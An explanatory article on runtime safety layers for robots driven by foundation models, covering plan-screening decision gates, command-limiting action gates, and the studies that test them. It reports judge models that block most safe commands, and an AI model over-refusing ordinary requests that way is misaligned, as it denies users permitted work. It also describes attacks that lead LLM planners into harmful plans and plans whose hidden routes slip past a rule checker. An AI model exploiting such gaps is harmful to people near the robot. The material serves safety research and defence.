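# Decision Gates and Action Gates: How a Robot's Safety Layer Intervenes at Runtime

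## What the intervention layer is and where it sits in a robot

The intervention layer is the part of a robot's safety system that blocks, changes or replaces what the robot is about to do when something signals a risk. It matters most in robots that run on foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind chatbots and image recognition, because nobody can list in advance everything such a robot may attempt. The layer usually has two parts. A decision gate checks plans before the robot starts on them, and an action gate checks commands just before they reach the motors.

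A household robot might be told to clear up the kitchen after dinner. A planner, often a large language model, turns the instruction into a plan, which is a sequence of steps in words or code, such as putting the mugs in the dishwasher, wiping the counter and dealing with whatever lies beside the sink. Each step calls a skill, such as grasping a mug. While the skill runs, a controller produces commands, which are numbers that set where each joint goes next or how hard each motor pushes. A plan may last for minutes, but commands come much faster. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run. One of its networks sets joint targets 200 times a second, and another sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second.

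Monitors sit alongside this chain. A monitor observes the robot and its surroundings and outputs a risk signal, which may be a score, an alarm, or a description of where the danger is and how large it is. It does not intervene. In the kitchen, one monitor might compare the camera's picture of the counter with depth sensor readings, another might assess the plan, and a third might track the distance between the arm and the nearest person.

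Now suppose the object beside the sink is a phone, and the plan puts it in the washing-up bowl with the cutlery. The plan monitor raises its signal and the decision gate rejects the plan. Either the planner writes a new one or the robot asks its owner what to do. Suppose the new plan is harmless and the arm sets off with a mug. Halfway there, the owner reaches across the counter. The plan is still good, but the next few commands are now unsafe, so the action gate slows the arm or bends its path.

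A single check would struggle to do both jobs. A collision filter works with positions, speeds and distances, so it would allow a robot to lower a phone into water. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms controlled by commercial models and recorded Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into a bowl of water. A language model can recognise that mistake, but it is far too slow to stop the arm from hitting the owner's hand. One general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check in their tests, and a robot like Figure's sends 20,000 actuator commands in that time. Zhu and colleagues switched to faster models that only score a proposal, but timing remains a problem. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that where milliseconds count, the delay from a safety check can make a correct decision useless.

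### The architecture of Kim and colleagues

The division into a decision gate and an action gate follows *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues), a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper places a "modular safety guardrail" between the robot's models and its body, through which every perception, plan and command must pass. The guardrail has a monitoring layer, which assesses risk, and an intervention layer, which contains the two gates and has the authority to act.

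The monitoring layer takes in the outputs of perception, planning and control through channels separate from the robot's main pipeline. Extra sensors can cross-check the camera data, a second language model can criticise a plan, and a control-theoretic monitor can detect when a joint nears its limit. These checks work on data that an outsider can inspect, such as image regions, candidate plans, trajectories and commands, and use a model's internal numerical representations only if its designers expose them.

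Kim and colleagues call for both external and internal modularity. External modularity means that the guardrail shares no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the models it checks, and as little training data as possible. Otherwise, the guardrail could share the planner's blind spots and pass its mistakes. Internal modularity divides the guardrail into specialised submodules, each checking for one type of failure at its own speed, so that an engineer can test or replace the collision check without changing the plan check.

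Kim and colleagues admit that external modularity is hard to achieve. A decision gate that can recognize that water damages phones will often be a foundation model too. Even models from different companies may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so two of them may well miss the same hazard. The paper calls for ways to measure this shared risk of failure but does not provide one.

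The authors also distinguish three kinds of safety:

- **Action safety** keeps the robot's motion within physical limits: no collisions, no joint past its range, no excessive force.
- **Decision safety** concerns whether an act makes sense given what the objects are and what the task is. One of their examples is that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove.
- **Human-centred safety** concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period of contact.

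The action gate enforces action safety, and the decision gate covers decision safety and human-centred safety. In the kitchen, keeping clear of the owner's hand is a matter of action safety, and the phone is a matter of decision safety. A robot that breaks nothing can still fail on human-centred safety, for example by swinging round without warning until its owner no longer wants to be in the room. Human-centred safety is the least suited to a gate, because a gate needs a threshold before it can reject anything, and Kim and colleagues describe people's sense of safety as subjective, changeable and hard to write down as a fixed constraint.

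Speed is not their only reason for having both gates. A sound plan can become dangerous during execution if the arm drifts off its path, the robot misjudges its position, or something bumps into it. Without a decision gate above it, an action gate would have to counter a bad plan one command at a time, causing many needless stops.

All of this is a proposal. The paper reports no experiments, and the deployment examples it calls existence proofs are hypothetical scenarios, so it supports the word "necessary" in its title only by argument.

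### Simplex and runtime assurance

The idea of running an untrusted controller with a trusted one as backup is decades older than robots with language models. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the Simplex architecture as a remedy for factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to upgrade the software. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a line manager persuades the company to drop a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had brought production down. Running several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. The old computers outvote the upgraded ones if engineers upgrade only a minority, and a bug in the new code takes the whole system down if they upgrade the majority.

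Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a compact definition of how Simplex works. An advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, normally runs the system. A simpler baseline controller, whose safety engineers have verified, can take over from it. This is the fallback policy. A decision module, also verified, switches between them. (Despite its name, the module has little in common with a decision gate, since it works on physical states and never on plans.)

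Knowing when to switch is difficult. A state is admissible if it violates no safety constraint, but waiting to switch until the system is about to leave the admissible states is too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Simplex therefore uses a smaller set R of recoverable states, or recovery set. If the system starts in R with the baseline controller in charge, it stays in R for as long as that controller runs. Every state in R is admissible, so the system also stays safe during that time.

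The decision module checks the state only once per control period, so it cannot wait until the state reaches the edge of R either. A common method is to shrink R by the largest change possible in one period and switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set. In the version by Mehmood and colleagues, the advanced controller gets control back only once the state is safe by a margin of several periods, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

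Aviation adopted the same principle. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller could handle.

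Such mechanisms are generally called runtime assurance, and Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial on it with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then called for a pull-up, and the instructor shouted over the radio three times. These risk signals were accurate, but the unconscious pilot could not act on them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

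A runtime assurance mechanism takes the current state and the primary controller's proposed input, and outputs a safe input as close to the proposed one as possible. It works the same way whether the primary controller is a student pilot or a neural network. Engineers can therefore replace the controller without repeating the safety verification, which is a large part of the appeal for robots whose models change every few months.

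The action gate comes directly from this work. The decision gate has much less earlier work behind it, because there is no obvious counterpart to the baseline controller in a kitchen. Nobody has a simple, verified program for clearing up, or an equation for the set of plans from which a household can recover. The latest attempt to extend Simplex to foundation models has the same gap. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) separate capability from authority. The model proposes behaviour, which takes effect only while the monitored safety conditions hold. But the fallbacks they list, such as emergency braking, a safe hover or restricted speed, are all physical.

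### The case for safety inside the model

Kim and colleagues argue against several views, including that safety should be trained into the model itself, though there is a good case for that one. A gate doesn't change the model, so if a robot keeps planning to wash phones, the gate will keep blocking it and the kitchen will stay dirty. Training can stop the model from proposing the bad plan in the first place, and it doesn't have to add any delay while the robot is moving. It also works on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands and often produce no plan to check.

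Recent results support it too. *ShieldVLA* (2026) fine-tunes VLAs using a learned estimate, based on camera images, of where the robot can still operate safely. Training rewards task progress inside that region and recovery near unsafe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method cut accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA, an earlier safety-training method. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs predicted by a video model, so the policy can learn from predicted accidents rather than real ones. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the company's reasoning model for robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear.

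Kim and colleagues reply that even a well-trained model will at some point meet a scene unlike its training data, and when it fails there, no outside mechanism stops the wrong output from reaching the motors. *VLSA* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning typically treats safety as a penalty in the reward, so training makes violations less frequent without setting a boundary that the robot cannot cross. The results for *ShieldVLA* fit this description, since a 57% cut in the safety cost leaves 43% of it in place.

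Developers of these models are also cautious. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes how its models stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but notes that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for its on-device VLA, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a layered approach in which a separate reasoning model handles semantic safety. Zheng and colleagues consider a fully verified or intrinsically safe general-purpose model "technically remote".

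The reply is right that training makes unsafe actions less frequent but doesn't limit how harmful the worst one can be. Gates may still work poorly in practice, because they can block harmless plans and they depend on the accuracy of their monitors. Kim and colleagues present the guardrail as a complement to further training, so the disagreement is about which mechanism should have final control before the motors move. An independent check is the better choice, at least for physical limits that engineers can write down.

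### Robots with a plan and robots without one

How much of the two-gate design a robot can use depends on what its models expose. The kitchen robot with a language-model planner produces a readable plan as well as commands, so both gates have something to check. Kim and colleagues also consider a warehouse robot that uses a foundation model only to recognise objects and leaves planning and control to conventional software. This robot might mistake a glass container for a plastic one and grip it too hard. Its decision gate is optional and mainly keeps plans from relying on doubtful recognition.

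Some newer robots combine a planner with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which a reasoning model works out the steps of a task and a separate VLA carries them out. A decision gate would fit naturally between the two. Google DeepMind's benchmark for this arrangement, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run a particular function). That ability is useful, but it means the planner is checking its own decisions, which external modularity is meant to avoid.

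Figure's humanoid has a similar hierarchy but gives a gate much less to check. Its top network interprets the scene and sequences behaviours, then passes down "semantic latents", internal numerical codes that the next network turns into joint targets. A monitor that works only on explicit plans and commands has almost nothing to assess between the two networks.

A pure VLA lacks even that intermediate stage. In the scenario Kim and colleagues describe, the robot bypasses the decision gate, and the action gate becomes the main safeguard. It corrects commands near obstacles and joint limits. When the model's uncertainty is high, the gate triggers a fallback, such as pulling the arm back. The nearest thing to a plan in many of these models is an action chunk, a short run of future movements. According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, the VLA π0 predicts 50 actions at a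 time and carries out 16 or 25 of them, or 0.5 to 0.8 seconds of motion, before it computes new ones. A chunk consists of numbers for the robot's movements, and nothing in it identifies a phone or a bowl of water.

This matters because, as Li and colleagues report, such unified models are becoming the dominant design for general-purpose robots. Kim and colleagues accept that, with these models, their scheme provides mainly action safety, plus limited decision safety from the uncertainty signal. Uncertainty is a poor substitute for a check on meaning because a VLA can assign a high probability to putting the phone in the bowl. A decision gate could still screen the owner's instruction, but an instruction to clear the kitchen doesn't mention the phone.

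## The decision gate: screening plans before the robot acts

A decision gate needs the plan, a world model (a description of the objects, people and places around the robot), rules, and the risk signals from the monitors. It checks the plan against the other inputs, then approves it, rejects it or asks the user a question.

Kim and colleagues have the gate block a plan when the combined risk signals exceed a threshold, but they don't prescribe a particular test. For a household robot, they suggest written rules, a language model that judges the plan, and a statistical measure of uncertainty. Researchers have built gates using each of these methods, usually combining the monitor and gate in one program.

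### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents RoboGuard, which checks plans against written rules for robots that use a language model as planner. Before the robot starts work, its designer supplies the rules in ordinary English and a list of the functions the planner may call, such as `goto` for driving to a region and `inspect` for examining an object. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

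The world model is a graph, which the robot's mapping software updates as the robot moves. Its nodes are regions and objects, including people. A link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

A program cannot check a plan against "harm nobody", because the rule doesn't refer to any specific place or function. RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model, which the paper calls the root-of-trust model, to translate the rules into constraints for the current scene. This model receives the rules, the functions and the graph, but not the user's instruction, so a manipulative instruction cannot reach it. It works through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and expresses the resulting constraints in linear temporal logic.

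Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not" (written `!`): G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The constraint `G(!goto(region_2))` means that the robot must never go to region 2. Constraints can also depend on what came before. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway `a`, the root-of-trust model can write `G(goto(a) -> F(!goto(a)))`, which means that whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must later do something other than go there.

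Take a world with only two regions. The robot is in region 1, a person is in region 2, and the only function is `goto`. From the rule about harm, the root-of-trust model produces `G(!goto(region_2))`. The planner proposes `goto(region_1)` followed by `goto(region_2)`. The check then runs as follows:

1. The software turns the plan into a sequence of events, here one visit to each region.
2. It turns the constraint into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Two are enough here: "no violation yet", where the automaton starts, and "violated".
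3. It feeds in the events in order. The visit to region 1 changes nothing. The visit to region 2 moves the automaton to "violated", and no later event can move it back.
4. It looks at the final state. Since that state is "violated", the plan fails. A plan with only the first step would have passed.

The constraint is imprecise, because it also stops the robot from bringing that person a glass of water. The root-of-trust model is instructed not to be too conservative, but it still determines how much to forbid.

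### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always provides a safe plan, "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) argues for this property in general, using a block-stacking robot whose plans came from GPT-4. A symbolic validator approved only plans that followed the rules and reached the goal, so the robot executed only valid plans, however often GPT-4 proposed invalid ones.

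The theorem does not guarantee that the constraints are correct. If the root-of-trust model had failed to detect the person in region 2, it would have generated no constraint, the plan would have passed, and the theorem would still hold. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the generated constraints match what the designer would have considered safe in that setting.

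The paper's description of the checking stage also differs from its algorithm. According to the description, the stage produces a plan that follows the proposed one as closely as the constraints allow. The published Algorithm 1 returns the plan if it passes, but if it fails, the algorithm returns the safety specification, not a repaired plan. A specification such as `G(!goto(region_2))` rules out one destination but leaves open what the robot should do instead, and a robot that stands still forever satisfies it. Another component has to find a new plan or stop the robot. The algorithm also has no way to ask the user anything, although the planner has a function for that.

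### Tests of RoboGuard

The main tests used 70 prompts, ten wordings for each of seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or entering a dangerous area. Ravichandran and colleagues ran them in three simulated environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor) and randomly added and removed regions and objects. Without the guard, the strongest attack led the robot to execute unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state and the world model. All the safe tasks still went through.

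These figures are for GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI released in 2024, which served as both the planner and the root-of-trust model. Current models may be harder to manipulate as planners and may write better constraints as the root of trust.

The tests are also better evidence about sabotage than about honest mistakes. When the researchers asked the unguarded planner for the harmful behaviour outright, without an attack, it complied only 1.3% of the time. Most of RoboGuard's measured benefit therefore comes from stopping plans that attackers deliberately elicited, and the three rules cover the harms in those plans fairly directly. A planner that washes a phone by mistake is a different problem, and none of the three rules mentions property.

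Because the automaton applies its constraints exactly, the remaining failures come from the translation. The root-of-trust model had trouble with rules about timing and with objects such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon. In the office-building environments, unsafe plans got through 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step, and 12.8% when it wrote the constraints straight away. Making its output more random as well raised the figure to 25.7%.

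The researchers then tested RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with 35 harmful prompts. Under attack, the planner carried out all of them without RoboGuard and none with it. The paper attributes RoboGuard's success partly to scenes that were easier than the hardest simulated ones. One of these runs shows why a single check at the start is not enough. The prompt was to drive into a person, but the robot's map did not yet contain anyone, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the mapping software added a person, the root-of-trust model wrote a new constraint and RoboGuard blocked the approach.

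In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from RoboGuard, a rival to their own gate, SafeGate. They also tested SELP, which derives constraints from the wording of the command, and two general models prompted to act as judges. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o. In the table, a safe command counts as blocked if the gate rejected it or responded with a question about it.

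| Gate | Unsafe commands approved (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0 | 73 |

The comparison puts RoboGuard at a disadvantage. Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves, and they gave every system a command and a scene description, whereas RoboGuard is designed to check finished plans. Still, it is believable that many of its failures occurred because a gate that checks rules has no rule to apply when the danger lies in a missing fact or in a hazard that no rule mentions. For example, an instruction to take a bottle from the fridge to somebody in the bedroom breaks no written rule, but nobody has told the robot what is in the bottle.

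### When the plan hides what the robot will do

RoboGuard's designers say it depends on an accurate world model. If the camera misses the person in region 2, RoboGuard won't generate a constraint about that person. But an unsafe plan can pass the gate even when the world model is accurate and the rule is right.

If the example had a third region, reachable only through region 2, and the planner proposed `goto(region_3)`, the automaton would accept the plan because the event sequence contains no visit to region 2. The robot would then drive through region 2, where the person is standing. In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found this fault in RoboGuard. They ran 14 cases with the same planner that Ravichandran and colleagues used, and RoboGuard generated the correct prohibition on entering a construction area every time. It still passed two plans that named only a laboratory, or the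 laboratory and a mapping task there, although the route led through the construction area. It correctly blocked two plans that named the construction area and approved five safe ones.

The other five cases produced no verdict because the planner had written its inspection steps in a format that the checker could not read. Das and colleagues leave these cases out of their safety figures. That is fair in a study of verdicts, but a working robot has to respond when its checker fails, and it should treat a missing verdict as a rejection.

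GARV's remedy is to expand each step before the check. It uses the map to work out which regions `goto(region_3)` passes through and adds them to the event sequence. In 28 constructed cases, this exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right verdict on the 16 controls. The longer sequences raised the average time for RoboGuard's automaton check from 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds, not counting the expansion. (The call to the root-of-trust model takes far longer than either.)

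Checking one route may not be enough, because the navigation software might take another that is equally short but crosses the construction area. GARV can check every route the software is allowed to take and return either a certificate or an example of a violation. If the software can be made to follow a particular route, GARV can also search for a safe one. It found one in 72 of 90 trials on maps with a forbidden region on the shortest path. Deleting the forbidden region from the map worked equally well in all 90 trials, so the search is useful mainly for rules about order, such as a requirement to pass a checkpoint first. The study ran offline on fixed maps, and an outdated map or an undocumented side effect of a function would invalidate the certificate.

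Some plan checks don't need a language model. *SAGE* (2026) keeps a symbolic record of the scene and checks whether each step's preconditions are met, for example whether a container is open before the robot places something in it. Across four planning models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 steps that violated a precondition. The paper states that these checks make plans more valid but don't make their goals more correct. For example, putting a phone into an open bowl of water would pass because it meets every precondition.

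### A language model as judge

A judge-model gate gives a language model the plan and a description of the scene and asks whether the plan is safe, so it could flag the phone without a rule about phones. LEASH, the system Zhu and colleagues tested, also has a task gate that relies on a model's assessment.

Models vary greatly in how well they judge plans. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) took 750 household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviours into them, some as consecutive steps and others scattered among harmless ones. In one example, the robot pours detergent into a glass and later empties the glass into a coffee maker. Six models judged the plans. The weakest, Microsoft's Phi-4, caught 51% of the harmful ones, and the best, xAI's Grok-3-mini, caught 96%. The small GPT-4o-mini beat much larger models, so size did not explain the difference. For all six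 models, at least 90% of the plans they flagged were harmful. The models had the most trouble with plans in which belongings are lost, such as when keys, wallets or phones end up in the bin.

Altaweel and colleagues expected a judge to do better if it assessed one step at a time and kept a running record of the scene. This helped the weaker models, which tended to miss harmful steps scattered through a long plan. But the stronger models raised more false alarms, flagging repeated steps, such as switching a light on again, and wasteful ones, such as throwing away clean towels. For Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%.

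The judges in the test by Obi and colleagues were even more cautious. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved no unsafe commands, but between them they blocked 113 of 166 safe ones, including ordinary requests such as fetching a towel from a shelf. Such a gate would be useless in a home because the owner would soon switch it off. The two studies suggest that "use a strong model as judge" is not specific enough. The error rate depends on the model, the prompt and how much of the plan the judge receives at once, so a designer has to measure it for the exact combination in use.

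Designers also have to decide whether to give the judge the user's instruction. *PerceptTwin* (2026) runs the plan in a simulated copy of the scene and gives the judge the instruction and the states before and after, but none of the planner's other output. In the kitchen example, the phone would be under water in the second state, which is much easier to notice than one placement step in a long list. The judge needs the instruction to assess whether the owner wanted the result, but a manipulative instruction can then influence the judge as well as the planner. RoboGuard avoids this risk by withholding the instruction. *PerceptTwin* proposes judging after every skill to protect against manipulative instructions, but acknowledges that this is resource-intensive.

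Newer models still need a readable plan. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models could tell if short sequences of motion commands would cause a hazard. On 300 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, while a small network trained for the purpose scored 94.2%. The comparison favoured the small network, which had learned from about 25,000 labelled examples and also received predicted images of the outcome. The general models had camera views and an explanation of every number in the commands, but no examples or hazard rules. Even so, the general models' scores are too low for a gate, and they suggest that a general-purpose judge should assess plans in words and leave motion commands to another check.

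### Rules that the model writes as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) combines a vision-language model's judgment with code. Before each step, the model examines the scene, retrieves similar past cases from a memory, and writes short conditions in Python, which the interpreter runs. Switching on a microwave is safe with food inside but dangerous with a fork, so a condition can test what it contains. If a condition detects a hazard, RoboSafe blocks the step.

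A second set of conditions covers timing. They can require one step to come before another, to follow it immediately, or to follow it within a set number of steps. For example, the robot may have to turn off a stove after turning it on. If the robot breaks one of these conditions, RoboSafe inserts the missing step into the plan.

The tests used three GPT-4o agents in a simulated household, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guard. Without a guard, the agents carried out 84.1% of the hazardous tasks on average and completed 96% of the safe ones. With RoboSafe, they carried out 4.8% of the hazardous tasks and still completed 89% of the safe ones. With ThinkSafe, a guard in which a model simply judges each action, they carried out 7.6% of the hazardous tasks but completed only 24% of the safe ones. Writing the judgement down as a specific condition seems to make the guard much less likely to block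 harmless steps.

On long tasks with timing requirements, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.7%, which still left most of them unsafe. It has the same limitation as RoboGuard's theorem, because its interpreter exactly evaluates the conditions the model writes but cannot add any the model missed. RoboSafe also checks each step just before it runs, so the robot may already have begun a bad plan. In two trials on a real arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm only after it had picked up the knife or the wooden cube involved in the hazard. A gate that reviews the whole plan first could have refused it before the arm moved.

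### When the gate should ask

A robot sometimes needs a fact that the user could easily supply before it can approve or reject a plan. In SafeGate, a language model lists a command's possible hazards and any important missing information, such as the contents of a bottle or the age of the person receiving it. Fixed rules then determine the verdict. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It asks the user if a critical fact is missing, or if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented or whether a critical hazard exists. It also stops if a hazard has no entry in its library of safety conditions. The user then has to create one, which is a lot to expect of an ordinary user. Otherwise, SafeGate authorises the command and compiles conditions for checking the plan and its execution.

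SafeGate does well on clearly safe and clearly unsafe commands but poorly on ambiguous ones. It asked for more information on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, while the plain GPT-4o judge did so on 91.3%. Obi and colleagues describe SafeGate's behaviour as selective and say it needs further work, but they also define asking as the correct response to an ambiguous command, so SafeGate got most of them wrong. However, the GPT-4o judge also asked needless questions about 48.2% of the safe commands, compared with 4.8% for SafeGate.

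Conformal prediction offers a more principled threshold. It is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores, which may be badly calibrated, into a set of options with a known error rate. KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, applied it to robot planners. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes the procedure, which treats planning as a series of multiple-choice questions:

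1. The designer collects sample tasks from the kind of setting where the robot will work, each with its correct plan.
2. For each task, the software finds the step where the planner gave the correct action the lowest confidence. The task's score is 1 minus that confidence, so a high score means that the planner came close to missing the right answer.
3. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and takes the score that a share of about 1 − ε of the tasks do not exceed. Call this score q.
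4. On a new task, every action with a confidence above 1 − q goes into the set. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks.

Suppose there are 100 sample tasks and ε is 10%. With a small correction for sample size, q is the 91st score in ascending order. If that score is 0.7, every action with a confidence above 0.3 enters the set. If the instruction is to put the mug away, the planner might assign a confidence of 0.48 to the dishwasher, 0.41 to the cupboard and 0.06 to the shelf. Two actions are above the threshold, so the robot asks whether the mug is clean. A smaller ε would lower the threshold and lead to more questions.

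*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model that chooses between actions sampled from a robot's policy. The software predicts each action's outcome and describes it in words that the model can use to choose. This could give a robot without an explicit plan a limited form of decision gate. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε.

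The guarantee holds only on average over tasks like those in the sample, so a robot that moves from the sampled homes to a very different one loses it. It also limits how often the set omits the correct action, but not how harmful the resulting errors are. A planner that is confident about washing the phone still won't ask for help, and with ε at 10%, that mistake counts toward the permitted error rate just as putting a mug on the wrong shelf does. Conformal prediction is a good way to decide when an instruction is unclear, but a gate that relies on it still needs a separate test for danger.

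### Errors that the gate shares with the planner

RoboGuard's root-of-trust model is the same GPT-4o as its planner, except that it does not see the user's instruction. This helps against manipulation, because an attack has to pass through the instruction, but it does not help with hazards that GPT-4o fails to recognise. If the model misses a hazard when it writes the plan, it may well miss it again when it writes the constraints. RoboSafe comes closer to the independence that Kim and colleagues ask for, because it uses a Google model to check agents that run on an OpenAI model, though their warning about overlapping training data applies to that pair too.

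A gate gives less protection if it tends to miss the same hazards as the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a hazardous plan in one task out of 50, and the gate misses one hazardous plan in 20. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a hazardous plan gets through once in 1,000 tasks. If the gate misses the same hazards that the planner failed to recognise, one gets through every 50 tasks, as if there were no gate.

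The published tests cannot distinguish these cases. Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful steps into otherwise harmless plans, so they did not test the judges on a planner's own mistakes. Ravichandran and colleagues concentrated on attacks, and Obi and colleagues scored verdicts on commands. A better test would give the planner ordinary tasks in scenes with hidden hazards, keep the plans that go wrong without interference, and count how many of them the gate approves. Repeating the count with a gate built on a different model would show how much protection the independence adds.

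## The action gate: limiting commands as the robot moves

The action gate checks every command, even after the decision gate has approved a plan. Most action gates are safety filters, a form of runtime assurance. Gao and colleagues point out that a safety filter protects the robot even when no alarm has gone off.

### The parts of a safety filter

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, define a safety filter as a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. The fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure, not to complete the task. For an arm, it may be as simple as braking. Given the robot's current state and a proposed command, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe after that command. If so, the intervention rule lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes one that passes the check. An arm may therefore keep moving towards its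 owner's hand as long as it could still brake in time one step later.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the fallback can keep the robot safe at the start, the filtered robot stays safe whatever the main controller proposes. Every command that passes the check leaves the robot in a state where the fallback still works. If the next command fails, the robot can therefore use the fallback to stay safe.

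The proof holds for any fallback, but with a poor one the filter has to intervene earlier and more often. An arm with weak brakes, for example, can stop safely from fewer states. The proof assumes that people behave within limits the designer specified. If the designer assumed that hands near the counter move slowly, the guarantee doesn't cover an owner who lunges for a falling glass.

Intervention rules come in two main forms. A switch discards the proposed command and executes the fallback's command, as Simplex does. A projection replaces the proposed command with the closest permitted one. If the arm is carrying a mug past the owner's hand, a switch stops the arm, whereas a projection changes its path.

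Both forms usually leave the command alone until the safety margin reaches a threshold, and then intervene abruptly. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this a problem for robots that learn as they work. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, they instead blend the proposed command with a safe one. The robot executes (1 − λ) times the proposed command plus λ times the safe one, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. With λ at 0.25, a proposed speed of 0.6 m/s and a safe speed of zero give 0.45 m/s. Blending makes the slowdown gradual, but the blended command can be worse than either original. If the proposed command passes an obstacle on the right and the safe one passes it on the left, their average steers the robot straight into it. A blended gate therefore still needs a hard check behind it.

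### The barrier-function filter

The most common projection uses a control barrier function, written h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each control step, the filter receives a proposed command u₀ and solves a small optimisation problem for the command u that the robot will execute:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The first part keeps the change to the command as small as possible. The second limits how fast h can fall, using a positive constant α that the designer chooses. When h is large, the robot is far from danger and h can fall quickly. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so h cannot fall further and a robot that started in a safe state stays in one.

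Suppose an arm is moving straight towards an obstacle 0.5 m away and must keep a margin of 0.3 m. A suitable h is the distance minus the margin, which is 0.2 m, and dh/dt is minus the approach speed. With α at 2 per second, the constraint caps the approach speed at 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s. If the VLA's proposed speed is 0.6 m/s, the motors receive the closest permitted speed, 0.4 m/s. A proposed speed of 0.3 m/s would pass unchanged.

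The cap tightens as the arm gets closer to the obstacle. At 0.4 m away, h is 0.1 m and the cap is 0.2 m/s. If the VLA keeps commanding forward motion, the arm slows smoothly and never crosses the margin. After one second it is still about 3 cm outside. The constraint applies only to motion towards the obstacle, so if the proposed command also included 0.3 m/s sideways, the arm would keep that sideways motion and start to slide past.

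The value of α determines how late the robot brakes. With α at 10 per second, the cap in the same position would be 2 m/s, and the arm would do nearly all its braking in the last few centimetres. With a small α, the robot brakes earlier and more gently, but it also slows down in places where it was in no danger.

### Predictive filters and shields

Engineers have to find a barrier function in advance, which is difficult for a heavy arm whose momentum matters. A predictive filter instead searches, at every control step, for a short sequence of commands that ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, and whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds a sequence, the robot executes the first command and stores the rest. If the search fails at the next step, the robot follows the stored sequence to its end.

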